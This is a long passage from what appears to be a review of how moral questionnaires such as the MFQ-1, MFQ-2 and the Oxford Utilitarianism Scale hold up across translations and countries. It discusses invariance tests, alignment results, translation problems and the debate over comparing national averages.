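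None of the six countries used English, and Peru and Spain both used Spanish. The figures therefore show how badly the translations matched one another, but don't directly measure how far any of them departs from the original.

In the third set, the revised model ran in only two of nine countries, Brazil and Singapore. Estimates for the item about acting unfairly had been especially unstable, and a variant that simplified that item's role also ran in Ethiopia. Iurino and Saucier concluded that five factors were too many for these data.

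### Possible excuses for the questionnaire

Iurino and Saucier also listed reasons why their survey may have put the MFQ-1 at a disadvantage. Their respondents took part for money, while those in the 2011 study were curious volunteers. Everyone saw the items in the same order, which can make neighboring items correlate more than they should. The short form has only two items of each format per foundation, which was too few to estimate the separate factors they tried to add for the two formats. Samples of a few hundred people per country may also be too small for this kind of model.

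Two other questionnaires in the same survey did better than the MFQ-1. They were the Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works, and the Questionnaire Big Six, which measures personality. The Social Axioms Survey's model failed to run in only two countries. Careless respondents or generally poor translators would presumably have damaged the results of all three questionnaires. Iurino and Saucier think the Social Axioms Survey succeeded because researchers from several countries had developed it together, whereas the MFQ-1 was a Western product that others had to translate. They may be right, but moral words may also be harder to translate than statements about whether hard work is rewarded.

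### Thirty societies in two groups

Dogruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They also used the short form, with data from 30 societies, and compared WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) with the rest. According to a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, the five-foundation model fitted well in both groups and better than a two-foundation model. But the loadings differed between the groups, so metric invariance failed.

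Much of the contradiction comes from how the researchers grouped people. Iurino and Saucier tested the model in each country separately, whereas Dogruyol and colleagues tested it in two large pools. Larger pools make the estimates steadier, so the program is less likely to fail. But pooling can also hide differences within a group. If an item measures purity well in one non-Western translation and poorly in another, the combined loading will look ordinary.

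Pooling data from different countries can even create a foundation that exists in none of them. Suppose two loyalty items are uncorrelated within each of two equally large national samples, and each item has a standard deviation of 1 in both. Both items average 3.5 in one country and 2.5 in the other. In the combined data, the items have a covariance of 0.25 and a variance of 1.25 each, so they correlate at .20, solely because the countries' averages differ. Iurino and Saucier removed such differences before pooling their data. Studies that leave them in can make a factor look more coherent than it is.

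Atari and colleagues object to the WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups for another reason. They argue that societies lie along a continuum of cultural distance from the West, which a two-way split ignores. This criticism also matters for translation, because the non-WEIRD group has no common language whose wording could be checked.

A model with five foundations can fit better than its rivals and still fit poorly. Atari and colleagues note that studies in New Zealand, Sweden, Turkey and Iran all favored five factors over simpler structures, yet in every one of them the fit was well below the conventional cutoffs. Researchers who care about the theory may reasonably be somewhat reassured that five factors fit best, but this doesn't help those who want to compare averages, because both large studies found unequal loadings, which already rule out the scalar invariance that such comparisons require.

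### Iran, Belgium and Pakistan

When Dehghani and colleagues compared only Iran and the United States, rather than pooling many countries, the questionnaire still failed at the configural, metric and scalar levels. They also analyzed the answers as a network, linking items or foundations that tended to go together. The American network had two separate "islands," one of care and fairness and the other of loyalty, authority and purity. The Iranian network was denser and connected all five foundations.

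An Iranian's answers about care therefore reveal something about that person's views on purity or authority, which an American's do not. Religious teaching in Iran may link these concerns. The answers could also correlate because the Persian wording gives a religious tone to items from several foundations, or because some people tend to agree with most statements.

Reliability figures would not have revealed this problem, because the items of a scale can correlate well with one another and just as well with items from other scales. Akhtar, Francis and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society*, cite an Iranian study in which Cronbach's alpha for the Persian version ranged from .66 for care to .80 for purity, which is respectable for six-item scales. They also report that when Dehghani and colleagues extracted five factors from the Persian answers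 without assigning items to factors in advance, the result differed from the original five and was hard to interpret.

The Dutch short form also had low reliability. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave the back-translated version from the theory's website to 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium. Alpha ranged from .41 for fairness to .53 for authority. With four items per foundation, these values imply average correlations between items of only about .15 to .22. The five-foundation model failed to converge because fairness and purity were too highly correlated. That correlation is unexpected, since the theory's developers usually group fairness with care, and purity with loyalty and authority.

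De Buck and Pauwels then turned to simpler models. One general factor gave a CFI of .52, two factors gave .65, and three gave .72, so the fit improved with each added factor but was still not good. The study had nearly 1,500 respondents in a single language, so a small sample cannot explain the poor fit.

The same students also filled in the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which De Buck and Pauwels had translated themselves. It asks how much money a person would want for doing something objectionable, such as kicking a dog hard in the head. The answers range from nothing to a million euros, with a last option of "never for any amount of money." The five-factor model ran on this scale and reached a CFI of .94. Descriptions of concrete acts may keep their meaning in translation better than abstract considerations do, because they leave less room for interpretation. But a model with a single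 general factor already reached .90, so the scale may mostly measure how unwilling people are to do bad things for money. The study did not compare the Dutch answers with English ones on either questionnaire.

In Pakistan, Akhtar and colleagues used all 30 scored items, so the short form can't explain their results. Their 370 respondents were aged 18 to 26 and had lived in Punjab all their lives. The answers grouped by question format rather than by foundation. Twelve relevance items formed one scale (alpha = .89) and twelve judgment items formed another (alpha = .88). Each scale contained items from all five foundations, and the two scales correlated at only .29. Someone who rated cruelty as highly relevant to right and wrong was likely to rate disloyalty as highly relevant too, but not especially likely to agree that nobody should ever kill.

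Akhtar and colleagues had expected something like this, reasoning that Muslim respondents might hesitate to reject a statement that sounds virtuous but feel freer when rating how relevant a consideration is. Consistent with that, closeness to one's religion correlated at .23 with the judgment scale and at .03 with the relevance scale. Akhtar and colleagues do not report whether respondents read the questionnaire in English or Urdu, so the result is better evidence about the two formats than about any translation. Still, it resembles what Iurino and Saucier found in their first nine countries, and a translator cannot fix the problem by choosing better words.

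### Other translated moral questionnaires

The MFQ-1 is not the only questionnaire with these difficulties. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* reports only configural invariance for a survey of health professionals in California, urban France and urban China. The evidence on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is more informative because Oshiro and colleagues compared each of 14 translations separately with the English version. The scale is also simpler than the MFQ-1, since it measures only two traits. The table shows the highest level that each translation reached.

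| Highest level of invariance with English | Translations |
|---|---|
| None | Chinese, German, Greek, Hungarian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Serbian |
| Configural | Russian |
| Metric | French, Italian, Slovak, Spanish, Turkish |
| Scalar | None |

Linguistic distance does not explain the pattern. German is much closer to English than Turkish is, but the German translation failed at the first level. A careful procedure does not guarantee success either, since the German translation went through the network's full routine, as did all the others except the Turkish one.

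Oshiro and colleagues also estimated how much answers to each item would differ between two people with the same level of the trait, one reading English and the other the translation. They measured the differences in standard deviations and counted .70 or more as large. Most differences were small or medium. The only large ones were on two items in the Chinese and Russian translations. The difference on the item about an obligation to give away a kidney was .98 in Chinese and 1.01 in Russian, and the difference on the item about donating money one doesn't need was .87 in Chinese and .76 in Russian.

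Together, these differences shifted the total for impartial beneficence, which can range from 5 to 35, by about 5 points in Chinese, or a full point per item, and by less than 0.3 points in French. The Chinese figure is rough because the model behind it did not hold in Chinese. Although neither translation passed the scalar test, comparing raw totals would cause a serious error with the Chinese translation and hardly any with the French.

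In Hungarian and Spanish, the bilingual reviewers' few complaints fit these estimates well. The two Hungarian items with flagged grammar had the largest differences of all nine, .46 and .40, and the four flagged Spanish items included the two with the largest differences, .30 and .28. But no reviewer flagged anything in Chinese or Russian, where the differences were much bigger. Reviewers can apparently spot awkward sentences, which cause moderate differences, but miss whatever made the kidney item so different. The cause may not have been the wording, as attitudes to organ donation vary between countries.

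The six translations that reached at least configural invariance also went through alignment, together with the English version. No items deviated in French or Slovak, one did in Spanish, three did in English, and six did in Turkish, the only version that had not followed the common routine. Oshiro and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare scores from the French, Slovak and Spanish versions with one another. Scores from a translation may therefore be more comparable with those from another translation than with those from the original.

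Among translated moral questionnaires of this older generation, the Moral Vitalism Scale had the best result. It measures the belief that good and evil are real forces that influence people and events, with statements such as "There are underlying forces of good and evil in this world." *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020) tested the scale on 3,202 students, an average of 114 per group.

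Rudnev and colleagues first had to shorten the questionnaire from eight items to five. They dropped three reversed items, for which agreement meant disbelief in such forces, because the model failed in many groups when these were included. The five-item version still failed the ordinary tests. Requiring equal loadings across groups lowered the CFI by .045, and freeing some of the loadings and intercepts did not make the averages comparable.

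Rudnev and colleagues then tried approximate invariance, which allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between groups rather than requiring them to be equal. In their version, about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. This was still too strict for the intercepts, but the model passed once they allowed larger differences in the intercepts of three of the five items. Its fit value was .061, and the minimum was .05. They call this result partial scalar invariance and consider it sufficient for comparing the groups' averages on the latent variable. Western European groups scored low, and Asian groups, the United States and Northern Cyprus scored high.

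The scale was easier to translate successfully than the MFQ-1 because it had to measure only one trait consistently across languages, using five similarly worded statements. It also passed only after the items that could have identified people who agree with everything were removed. Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages may partly reflect this tendency.

Ignoring the failed test would have barely changed the ranking of the 28 groups. Their averages from the final model correlated at .99 with those from the exact scalar model, which was rejected for its poor fit. Mismatches in single items therefore seem to have been too small or too scattered to change the ranking much. But a shift that affects all five items alike could still distort the averages from both models, as might happen if a language's usual word for "evil" sounds milder than the English one.

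## Did the second version of the questionnaire solve the problem?

The MFQ-2 is clearly better than the MFQ-1. Its six-foundation model ran in all 19 nations of the main test, whereas Iurino and Saucier could not get the MFQ-1's five-foundation model to run in most of their countries. The invariance results are more mixed, because purity failed and loyalty barely passed. The test also covered far fewer translations than nations, so it reveals less about wording than it seems to.

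### From 116 items to 36

The lead author drafted 20 to 25 items for each foundation, and his colleagues added others. After seven meetings they agreed on 116 items. All were statements, because the new version dropped the relevance format. Many described emotional reactions, because the theory holds that moral judgments begin as quick intuitions. Respondents rated how well each statement described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Atari and colleagues chose this scale partly because survey researchers had told them about problems with asking people to agree or disagree.

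They then cut the list in four rounds.

| Date | Nations | Respondents | Languages | Items tested | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | United States, India | 840 | English | 116 | 90 |
| September 2020 | United States, India, Iran | 971 | English, Persian | 90 | 71 |
| January 2021 | United States, Ecuador, China | 1,549 | English, Spanish, Mandarin | 71 | 49 |
| May 2021 | 19 other nations | 3,902 | English and five others | 50, including one new item | 36 |

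In each round, the researchers looked for items that almost everyone endorsed or rejected, that repeated other items, or that were only weakly related to their moral foundation. They could therefore drop an item that worked badly in Spanish or Mandarin before the questionnaire was final. Nobody had done this for the MFQ-1, whose wording was settled in English first. Persian had less influence on the selection because only 100 of the 971 people in the second round took the questionnaire in Persian.

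The wording of three loyalty items also changed between the list of 116 candidates that Atari and colleagues published and the final questionnaire. In the list, one item says that everyone should love their own country, and another is about pride when someone from one's country wins an international competition. Both now refer to one's community. The third item was about the loyalty that makes a family strong and is now about a sports team. These three have the lowest loadings of the six loyalty items in the 19-nation test.

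The candidate items also included reversed statements, which people who care strongly about a foundation should reject. In the first round, Indians rated "Everyone should love their own country" higher than Americans did (4.30 against 2.87), but they also gave higher ratings to "I wish the world did not have nations or borders" (3.77 against 2.62). A person can sincerely hold both views, but the same pattern would appear if Indian respondents tended to give high ratings to any statement. The final version excluded all the reversed statements, so a high rating means more concern on all 36 items, and researchers can no longer check for this tendency by comparing opposite statements.

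### The test in 19 nations

For the main test, a professional company translated the items, and independent bilingual researchers checked the translations for fluency. The company, the checkers and the authors then settled any discrepancies. A survey firm selected respondents so that each nation's sample resembled its population in age, gender and political orientation.

The relevant model for comparing nations is the multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, in which each item belongs to one foundation. It had a CFI of .896, an RMSEA of .052 and an SRMR of .070. The CFI of .979 often given for the questionnaire comes from a different model, which pools all 3,902 people and allows every item to load on every foundation. Atari and colleagues call the multigroup result strong evidence of configural invariance. The RMSEA and SRMR support this, but the CFI is just below even the lenient cutoff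 of .90 that they mention in their supplement. When they analyzed each nation separately, the CFI averaged only .89, even after they let the errors of 21 pairs of items correlate.

They then used alignment, a method that estimates group averages while allowing for a limited share of mismatched items. Each foundation has six items in 19 nations, which gives 114 intercepts. The table shows how many of these differed, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

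| Foundation | Non-invariant intercepts | Share | Within the 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% | Yes |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% | Yes |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% | Yes |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% | Yes |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% | Yes |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% | No |

One more intercept would have put loyalty over the limit, and equality and loyalty would both have failed under the stricter 20% rule of thumb. But counting intercepts and loadings together lowers purity's share to 21%, so it passes. Counting them separately is more useful for comparing national averages.

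The loadings were almost perfectly invariant, with no differences for five of the foundations and only three out of 114 for purity. This supports research on how the foundations relate to other attitudes within countries. For example, *The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025) found that people who cared more about purity than others in their country were slightly more likely to think it wrong to have too much money. A purity item that is easier to agree with in one country than in another would not by itself produce that result.

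The worst purity item, which had ten parameters that differed between nations, is "the human body should be treated like a temple, housing something sacred within." Atari and colleagues suggest that people in different populations may respond to it differently. The image comes from the New Testament, where Paul calls the body a temple of the Holy Spirit, but English speakers also use it half-jokingly about diet and exercise. In Spanish, *templo* can mean an ordinary church. The Arabic *maʿbad* tends to suggest a non-Muslim place of worship, since Muslims pray in a mosque, and the Japanese *tera* is a Buddhist temple. A translation can therefore be correct word for word and still change the sentence's religious associations.

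The item is also a poor measure of purity in general. It loads at only .21 on purity, compared with .37 on authority. The items on natural medicines and foul language also load below .30 on purity, so the scale depends heavily on the much stronger items about chastity and virginity, and on the words translators choose for them.

Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing purity averages between groups. Yet they report that purity rises with a nation's cultural distance from the United States more than any other foundation does (r = .43), and they print a purity average for every nation. The printed averages appear to be plain averages of the six ratings for each foundation, which alignment does not correct, so mismatched items may still raise or lower the averages for the other five foundations too.

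A tendency to give high or low ratings could also have affected the averages without making the questionnaire fail the test. Egypt has the highest average on five foundations and the second highest on authority, while Japan has the lowest on every foundation except purity. Egyptians may care more about equal incomes, rewards for hard work, obedience and chastity than almost everyone else, but the same pattern would appear if Egyptians often chose the top of the scale whatever the question and Japanese respondents avoided it.

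### Nineteen nations but five translations

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, describes the main test as covering 19 countries and "diverse languages." The test used only six languages, including English. The table groups the countries by language and gives their average purity scores.

| Language | Nations and purity averages |
|---|---|
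| English | Ireland 2.51, New Zealand 2.58, South Africa 3.40, Kenya 3.58, Nigeria 3.80 |
| Spanish | Chile 2.54, Argentina 2.60, Mexico 2.81, Colombia 2.98, Peru 3.00 |
| French | Switzerland 2.95, Belgium 3.01, France 3.09 |
| Arabic | United Arab Emirates 3.74, Saudi Arabia 3.98, Egypt 4.19 |
| Japanese | Japan 2.63 |
| Russian | Russia 3.25 |
| Unclear | Morocco 3.93 |

Atari and colleagues list Morocco's language as Spanish, which is probably a misprint. Only a small minority of Moroccans speak Spanish, so a sample chosen to resemble the population could hardly have answered in it. Arabic is much more likely, and French is possible. Trager and Atari name the five languages of translation, but these include Spanish, Arabic and French, so the list doesn't settle which one was used in Morocco.

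Average purity scores for the English-speaking nations range from 2.51 to 3.80, which covers about three quarters of the range for all 19 nations. Large differences in purity scores can therefore arise without translation. The translations may still not be equivalent to the English, because wording can cause smaller differences alongside large cultural ones.

The alignment percentages do not show whether the translations are equivalent either. Japan supplies only six of the 114 intercepts for each foundation. If all six care items were faulty in Japanese, with some too easy to agree with and others too hard, 5.3% of the intercepts would differ, the same share found for care, the foundation with the best result. A faulty word in the Spanish version could count five times, once for each Spanish-speaking nation. The percentages thus depend partly on how many nations share a language, and a foundation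 can pass even if one translation is useless for comparisons.

Atari and colleagues attribute purity's failure mostly to Argentina, where all six intercepts were off, and Chile, where four were. But these two countries account for only ten of the 45 intercepts that were off, and the other 17 countries averaged about two each. Without Argentina and Chile, about 34% of the intercepts would still be off, if nothing else in the solution changed.

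Uniformly low ratings would not have made Argentina fail the test, so Argentines must have found some items unusually easy to agree with, and others unusually hard, compared with people elsewhere. Colombia, Mexico and Peru also used Spanish but caused fewer problems. Atari and colleagues do not report whether there was one Spanish text or several. If all five Spanish-speaking nations read the same one, the translation alone can't explain the difference, although a word may have different connotations in Buenos Aires and Lima. Invariance across nations is therefore not the same as invariance across translations, since two nations can fail the test with a shared translation or pass it with different ones.

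Comparing reliability across languages gives a rough idea of whether translation affected the questionnaire. Trager and Atari report Cronbach's alpha for 20 nations. (Their samples outside the United States add up to exactly 3,902 people, so they are almost certainly the same respondents, with 449 Americans added.) Purity has the lowest average alpha, .72, and falls below .70 in seven nations. Its alpha averages .76 in the six nations that answered in English and .71 in the other 14. For care, the averages are .86 and .87. Translation may therefore have slightly reduced the reliability of the purity scale, but not that of the care scale. However, the gap of .05 for purity is smaller than the range among the nations that answered in English, from .68 in Nigeria to .80 in New Zealand.

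A better test would group the intercepts by language, and anyone could run it because Atari and colleagues have made their data public. It would still leave out Persian and Mandarin, which were used only in the earlier rounds. The 19-nation test did not include the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador or China, so its results do not directly justify comparing Chinese scores with American ones.

### Later validations

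Most later studies have tested one language version in one country. They can show whether the six foundations appear in that version, but not whether its scores are comparable to those from the English version.

In Türkiye, the six-foundation model fitted very well among 1,099 people who resembled the population in age and gender. Two of the researchers translated the items independently, and two others reviewed the result. The team recruited 1,892 people but excluded 675 who did not complete the questionnaire and 118 who gave unusual combinations of answers. Excluding these 118 probably improved the fit, since a model describes people with unusual answers worst.

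The evidence from Iran depends on the method. In *The Revised Moral Foundations in Iran* (2025), Hazrati, Nejat and Daneshi gave a Persian version to two samples. With the first, of 392 people, they analyzed the answers without grouping the items in advance and found four factors, with loyalty, authority and purity merged into one. With the second, of 989, they specified the six foundations in advance, and the results supported them. These findings can both be true, since six foundations may describe the answers adequately even if Iranians do not separate three of them sharply. The reliabilities were acceptable and better than those of the MFQ-1.

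A study in Ghana is especially useful because it used the original English questionnaire, with no translation. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reexamined the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers, which Winkelkotte, Fobi and colleagues had already analyzed with other methods. The six-foundation model reached a CFI of .980 and an RMSEA of .043. (The CFI is not directly comparable with the .896 from the 19 nations, because this analysis treated the ratings as ordered categories, which often produces a higher CFI.) But alpha for purity was only .58, and purity correlated at just .19 with how religious the trainees considered themselves.

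One reason may be that the trainees were alike. They rated their religiosity at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and when people differ little, correlations tend to be low. English words can also have local meanings, so people given the same English text may not understand it the same way. Ghanaians call the priests of traditional religions "fetish priests," so the purity item about an acquaintance with a harmless "sexual fetish" may have had an unintended association for them, though no one has tested this.

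Besides the Polish version by Cantarero and colleagues, Spanish and Italian versions have appeared recently. In *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2*, Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández (2026) tested a Spanish adaptation in four studies, the largest with 956 people, and found adequate reliability. If its wording differs from the 2021 Spanish version, researchers could randomly assign people in one country to the two texts and measure the effect of wording alone. According to Musa and colleagues, the Italian version lacked scalar invariance between women and men, who presumably all read the same text. They also cite a study in which the loyalty items split into two factors, one for country and one for group.

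Musa and colleagues published their plan for a German version in March 2026, before collecting any data, and no results appear to be out yet. Two bilingual Germans translated the items independently, the team combined their versions, and a third person who had not seen the original translated the result back into English. The team plans to recruit about 1,200 people and test invariance between groups within Germany, such as women and men, but not between the German version and versions in other languages.

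The German answer scale may make such comparisons harder. The plan describes the MFQ-2 as having a seven-point scale, although the original has five points. It also places attention checks among the items, with the instruction to select "strongly agree," which suggests that German respondents rate how much they agree with a statement rather than how well it describes them. If the final version uses this format, a German average of 4 would be at the midpoint of the scale, while an average of 4 on the original is well above the midpoint. Converting the scores to a common scale would correct for the different number of points, but people may still answer differently when asked whether they agree with a statement than when asked whether it describes them.

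## Does a failed test mean a bad translation, and does it rule out comparison?

Nearly every translated moral questionnaire has failed the test that would justify comparing its average scores with those from another language. The failures also occur when everyone reads the same text, which suggests that poor translation isn't the main cause.

### Failures without a translation

In 2016 the psychologists Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and their colleagues published a comparison of Black and White students in the United States who had taken the MFQ-1. They had reason to expect problems because the theory links loyalty, authority and purity to both conservatism and religiosity, but Black Americans are on average both more religious and more liberal than White Americans. PsyPost reports that almost nine in ten participants in the study used to create the questionnaire were White.

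The two samples included 1,183 students, and in both the loadings were equal across the groups but the intercepts were not. Black and White students with the same level of a moral concern gave different answers to some of the same English sentences. Some students may have read "respect for authority" and thought of the police, while others thought of a pastor, but we cannot tell from the ratings. Because the loadings were equal, Davis and colleagues could still compare how the foundations relate to politics. Concern for authority and purity was less closely tied to conservatism among the Black students than among the White students.

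The original English items do not fit the five-foundation model well in Britain either. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, gave the MFQ-1 and nine extra items about liberty to two groups of British residents. In the second group, of 322 people, the five-foundation model had a CFI of .73. The revised Polish translation had reached .77, but with a model that allowed some errors to correlate. Harper and Rhodes preferred three factors, which they called traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Traditionalism combined items on authority, purity and love of country. The three-factor model had a CFI of .77 at first and reached .87 only after they removed five items.

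Harper and Rhodes provide an English baseline for judging translations, although they did not test invariance. They compared the scores of different parties' voters without checking whether the items worked the same way for each group. Among the 428 people in their first group, the statement that justice is the most important requirement for a society loaded no higher than .25 on any of five factors. This is one of the ten items that the Polish translators altered. Someone who saw it perform badly in Polish might blame the Polish wording, although it also performs badly in English.

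Question format accounts for part of the poor fit. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analyzed five samples totaling 464,229 people and found that models of the MFQ-1 fitted much better when they distinguished relevance items from judgment items. The foundations may also be too broad. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) tested earlier models on 2,271 people, found that none fitted adequately, and built a new one that separates loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and purity from sanctity. A translator choosing between a word for cleanliness and a word for holiness may therefore be choosing between two concerns that the original questionnaire combines.

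### One Spanish text in three countries

In *Validation of the Moral Foundation Vignettes in Latin America*, Jimenez Leal, Carmona and colleagues (2025) tested a Spanish version of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a questionnaire of short scenes, on 1,650 people in Colombia, Peru and Argentina. Two Colombians translated the 90 scenes independently, and a third translator put the adapted text back into English. Speakers of Peruvian and Argentinian Spanish then adjusted the Spanish text for their countries. In one scene, a US swimmer cheers when a Chinese opponent beats his teammate. The swimmer became a cyclist in the Colombian version, a surfer in the Peruvian and a tennis player in the Argentinian.

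The invariance test used the 52 scenes that worked in every version and included the original American data. With seven factors, the CFI was .840 when each country had its own parameters and .845 when the loadings had to be equal. (It can rise slightly because it adjusts for a model's simplicity.) Requiring equal intercepts lowered it to .787, a drop almost six times as large as Chen's rule allows. In a separate analysis of single items, 45 of the 52 scenes showed uniform differential functioning, which corresponds to a changed intercept, and 12 showed the nonuniform kind.

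Since one of the four groups had read English, some of these differences may come from translation. Others may come from the local adaptations, because cheering against a cyclist is not quite the same offense as cheering against a surfer. But at least one scene also produced different responses in two countries that both used Spanish. At the same level of concern for fairness, Argentinians were more inclined than Peruvians to condemn a politician who uses tax money to extend his house. Similarly, on the MFQ-2, Argentina and Chile failed on purity more than other Spanish-speaking nations did.

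The loyalty scenes caused the most problems. After rating each scene, respondents chose the kind of norm it violated, and they recognized loyalty violations least often, in 57% of cases in Colombia, 60% in Peru and 54% in Argentina. In one loyalty scene, a cyclist celebrates his teammate's defeat, and 36% of the Colombian respondents did not consider this wrong at all. Jimenez Leal and colleagues had to drop half of the 16 loyalty scenes in Colombia.

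They suspect that the questionnaire defines loyalty too narrowly. The answer option gave "betrayal of a group" as its example, but people also owe loyalty to individuals. In a related study, the team built loyalty scenes from examples typical of the local culture, and respondents recognized them about as well as scenes about care or liberty. A better Spanish translation of the American scenes would probably not have achieved this, because the problem was the choice of scenes.

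Researchers can also look for the cause of a failed test by checking whether an item's intercept varies with conditions in each country. In *Context Matters*, Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026) did this with a European survey question about concern for the living conditions of Europeans, immigrants and humanity. The item on immigrants worked differently depending on factors such as how many immigrants a country receives and how much its culture values equal treatment. They consider translation an unlikely cause because the survey has strict quality standards, but a strict procedure did not prevent problems with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. A similar analysis of the purity items could include both a country's religiosity and its language, if enough countries share each language.

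### Bilinguals who answer in different languages

Randomly assigning bilingual people to one language version of the questionnaire separates language from country more directly. The closest study to this design was done in northeastern Italy. In *Moral judgments in native, regional, and foreign languages*, Peressotti, Lorenzoni and Miozzo (2023) randomly assigned 382 speakers of Italian and English to one of those languages. They did the same with 262 speakers of Italian and Venetian, a regional language that people mostly use with family and friends. Everyone rated 20 agreement statements from the MFQ-1, four per foundation, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows the estimated averages they report.

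| Foundation | Italian | English | Difference | Italian | Venetian | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.44 | 3.90 | +0.46 | 3.26 | 3.56 | +0.30 |
| Fairness | 3.77 | 3.83 | +0.06 | 3.81 | 3.96 | +0.15 |
| Loyalty | 1.37 | 1.64 | +0.27 | 1.89 | 1.88 | -0.01 |
| Purity | 2.22 | 2.57 | +0.35 | 3.09 | 3.12 | +0.03 |

The language effect was statistically significant for care and purity and just missed significance for fairness. For loyalty, only English raised the scores. The gap of 0.46 for care is large, since care scores in Harper and Rhodes's British samples had a standard deviation of about 0.8. If a survey found a gap like this between Italy and Britain, many readers would attribute it to national character.

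Peressotti and colleagues attribute the results to where people use each language. Italians discuss moral questions in Italian at school, in church and in the media, so reading a statement in Italian may bring more counterarguments to mind and lead to more moderate ratings. They rarely use English or Venetian in these settings. This fits the finding that English, a foreign language, and Venetian, a childhood language, had similar effects on care.

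However, both comparisons used the same Italian text. If the Italian wording of one or two care items is unusually hard to agree with, care scores will be higher in both English and Venetian, even if memory plays no part. The team translated the questionnaire from English into Venetian, from Venetian into Italian and from Italian back into English. They then checked the results by back-translation, which often misses shifts in connotation, but did not test for invariance. Their data are public, so someone could check whether the gap is confined to a few items, which would suggest a wording problem, or spread across all of them.

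People may also judge differently in a foreign language regardless of wording, for example because the language stirs weaker emotions. Most research on this uses dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save several others. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a meta-analysis found a very small effect, and only for dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim. If this also holds for questionnaires, a foreign language alone is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation.

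Testing people who learned both languages early reduces this problem. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, gave 52 students who spoke Catalan and Spanish 16 dilemmas, half in each language, and found that language had no effect on their choices. But Wong and Ng (2018), in *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, found that language affected the answers of 86 early speakers of English and Chinese, depending on which language was dominant. Switching between Catalan and Spanish may have made no difference because the two languages are closely related and share a cultural setting. Both studies used dilemmas, so they can't show whether a word such as "chastity" has the same connotations in both languages.

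Apparently no one has published a study in which the same bilinguals took a full moral foundations questionnaire in both languages and researchers then tested each item for invariance. In such a study, participants might remember their first answers and repeat them, so the sessions would have to be weeks apart. Bilinguals may also understand a word partly through its equivalent in their other language, and so miss a difference that would affect someone who speaks only one.

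### Closed scales and the limits of the test

Researchers also disagree about whether a failed test should stop them from comparing averages. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that many failures are a product of arithmetic. They start from the facts that rating scales in international surveys have a fixed top and bottom and that countries' averages can be far apart.

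On a scale from 0 to 5, a group with an average of m can have a variance of at most m × (5 − m). The standard deviation can therefore be as high as 2.5 when the average is 2.5, but no higher than 0.7 when the average is 4.9. When nearly everyone gives the top rating, the items can vary together only slightly, so their loadings can look weak even if people understand the items well.

Intercepts can shift for the same reason. Suppose two care items each have a loading of 1 and average 4.2 and 2.5 in one country. In a second country, where concern for care is one unit higher, the model predicts averages of 5.2 and 3.5. Because the scale stops at 5, the first item might average only 4.7. The test then shows a half-point lower intercept for that item in the second country, although people in both countries understand it the same way.

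*Against the Mainstream* (2023), a reply to critics by the same team, concludes that standard tests are inconclusive when groups have very different averages. If this holds for moral questionnaires, a failed test is not enough to reject a comparison between, say, Egypt and Ireland, whose purity averages on the MFQ-2 are 4.19 and 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 5. The translation could still be bad. Very different averages also don't explain every failure. Argentina's purity average of 2.60 is almost the same as New Zealand's 2.58, and neither is close to the end of the scale, yet all six of Argentina's purity intercepts were off.

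Welzel and colleagues would judge a questionnaire mainly by its external linkages, meaning whether national averages correlate with conditions they should be related to in theory. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a response to the methodologist Maksim Rudnev, Welzel complains that scholars reject useful measures because the items do not cohere, even when these linkages are strong.

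Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answered in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of these arguments are wrong. They object to the premise that value scores are "formative." In a formative measure, the items together define the score, as the prices of bread, rent and fuel define a cost-of-living index, so the items don't have to correlate. In a "reflective" measure, an underlying trait causes the answers, so the items should rise and fall together.

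Moral Foundations Theory depends on the reflective view, because it describes each foundation as an evolved concern that produces people's judgments. A researcher could instead define purity as simply the average of six opinions about chastity, God, disgust and nature. But translation could still change what is being averaged, just as a price index would be wrong if one country recorded the price of cake instead of bread. If the Persian word for chastity covers modest behavior in general, one of the six opinions in the Iranian average is about something broader than chastity.

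Meuleman and colleagues also point out that there are factor models for ordered categories. These treat a rating of 5 as "at or above the highest step" and do not require average ratings to keep rising in a straight line. In the example with the two care items, researchers could use such a model to tell that ratings of the easier item had reached the top of the scale. The model has less information when almost everyone in a country gives the same rating.

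### Correlations as a test of validity

For translated questionnaires, Meuleman and colleagues' most serious objection is that external linkages, the correlations between countries' scores and national conditions, depend on comparable scores. A wording problem that raises one country's score also changes these correlations.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) nevertheless defend this kind of evidence. In their view, invariance testing grew out of a concern for fairness in hiring and university admissions. In those settings, a difference between cultural groups that has nothing to do with ability is a bias that testers should remove. In research on culture, the same difference may be what the researcher wants to study. Strict standards would then favor countries where people disagree and exclude those with a strong consensus.

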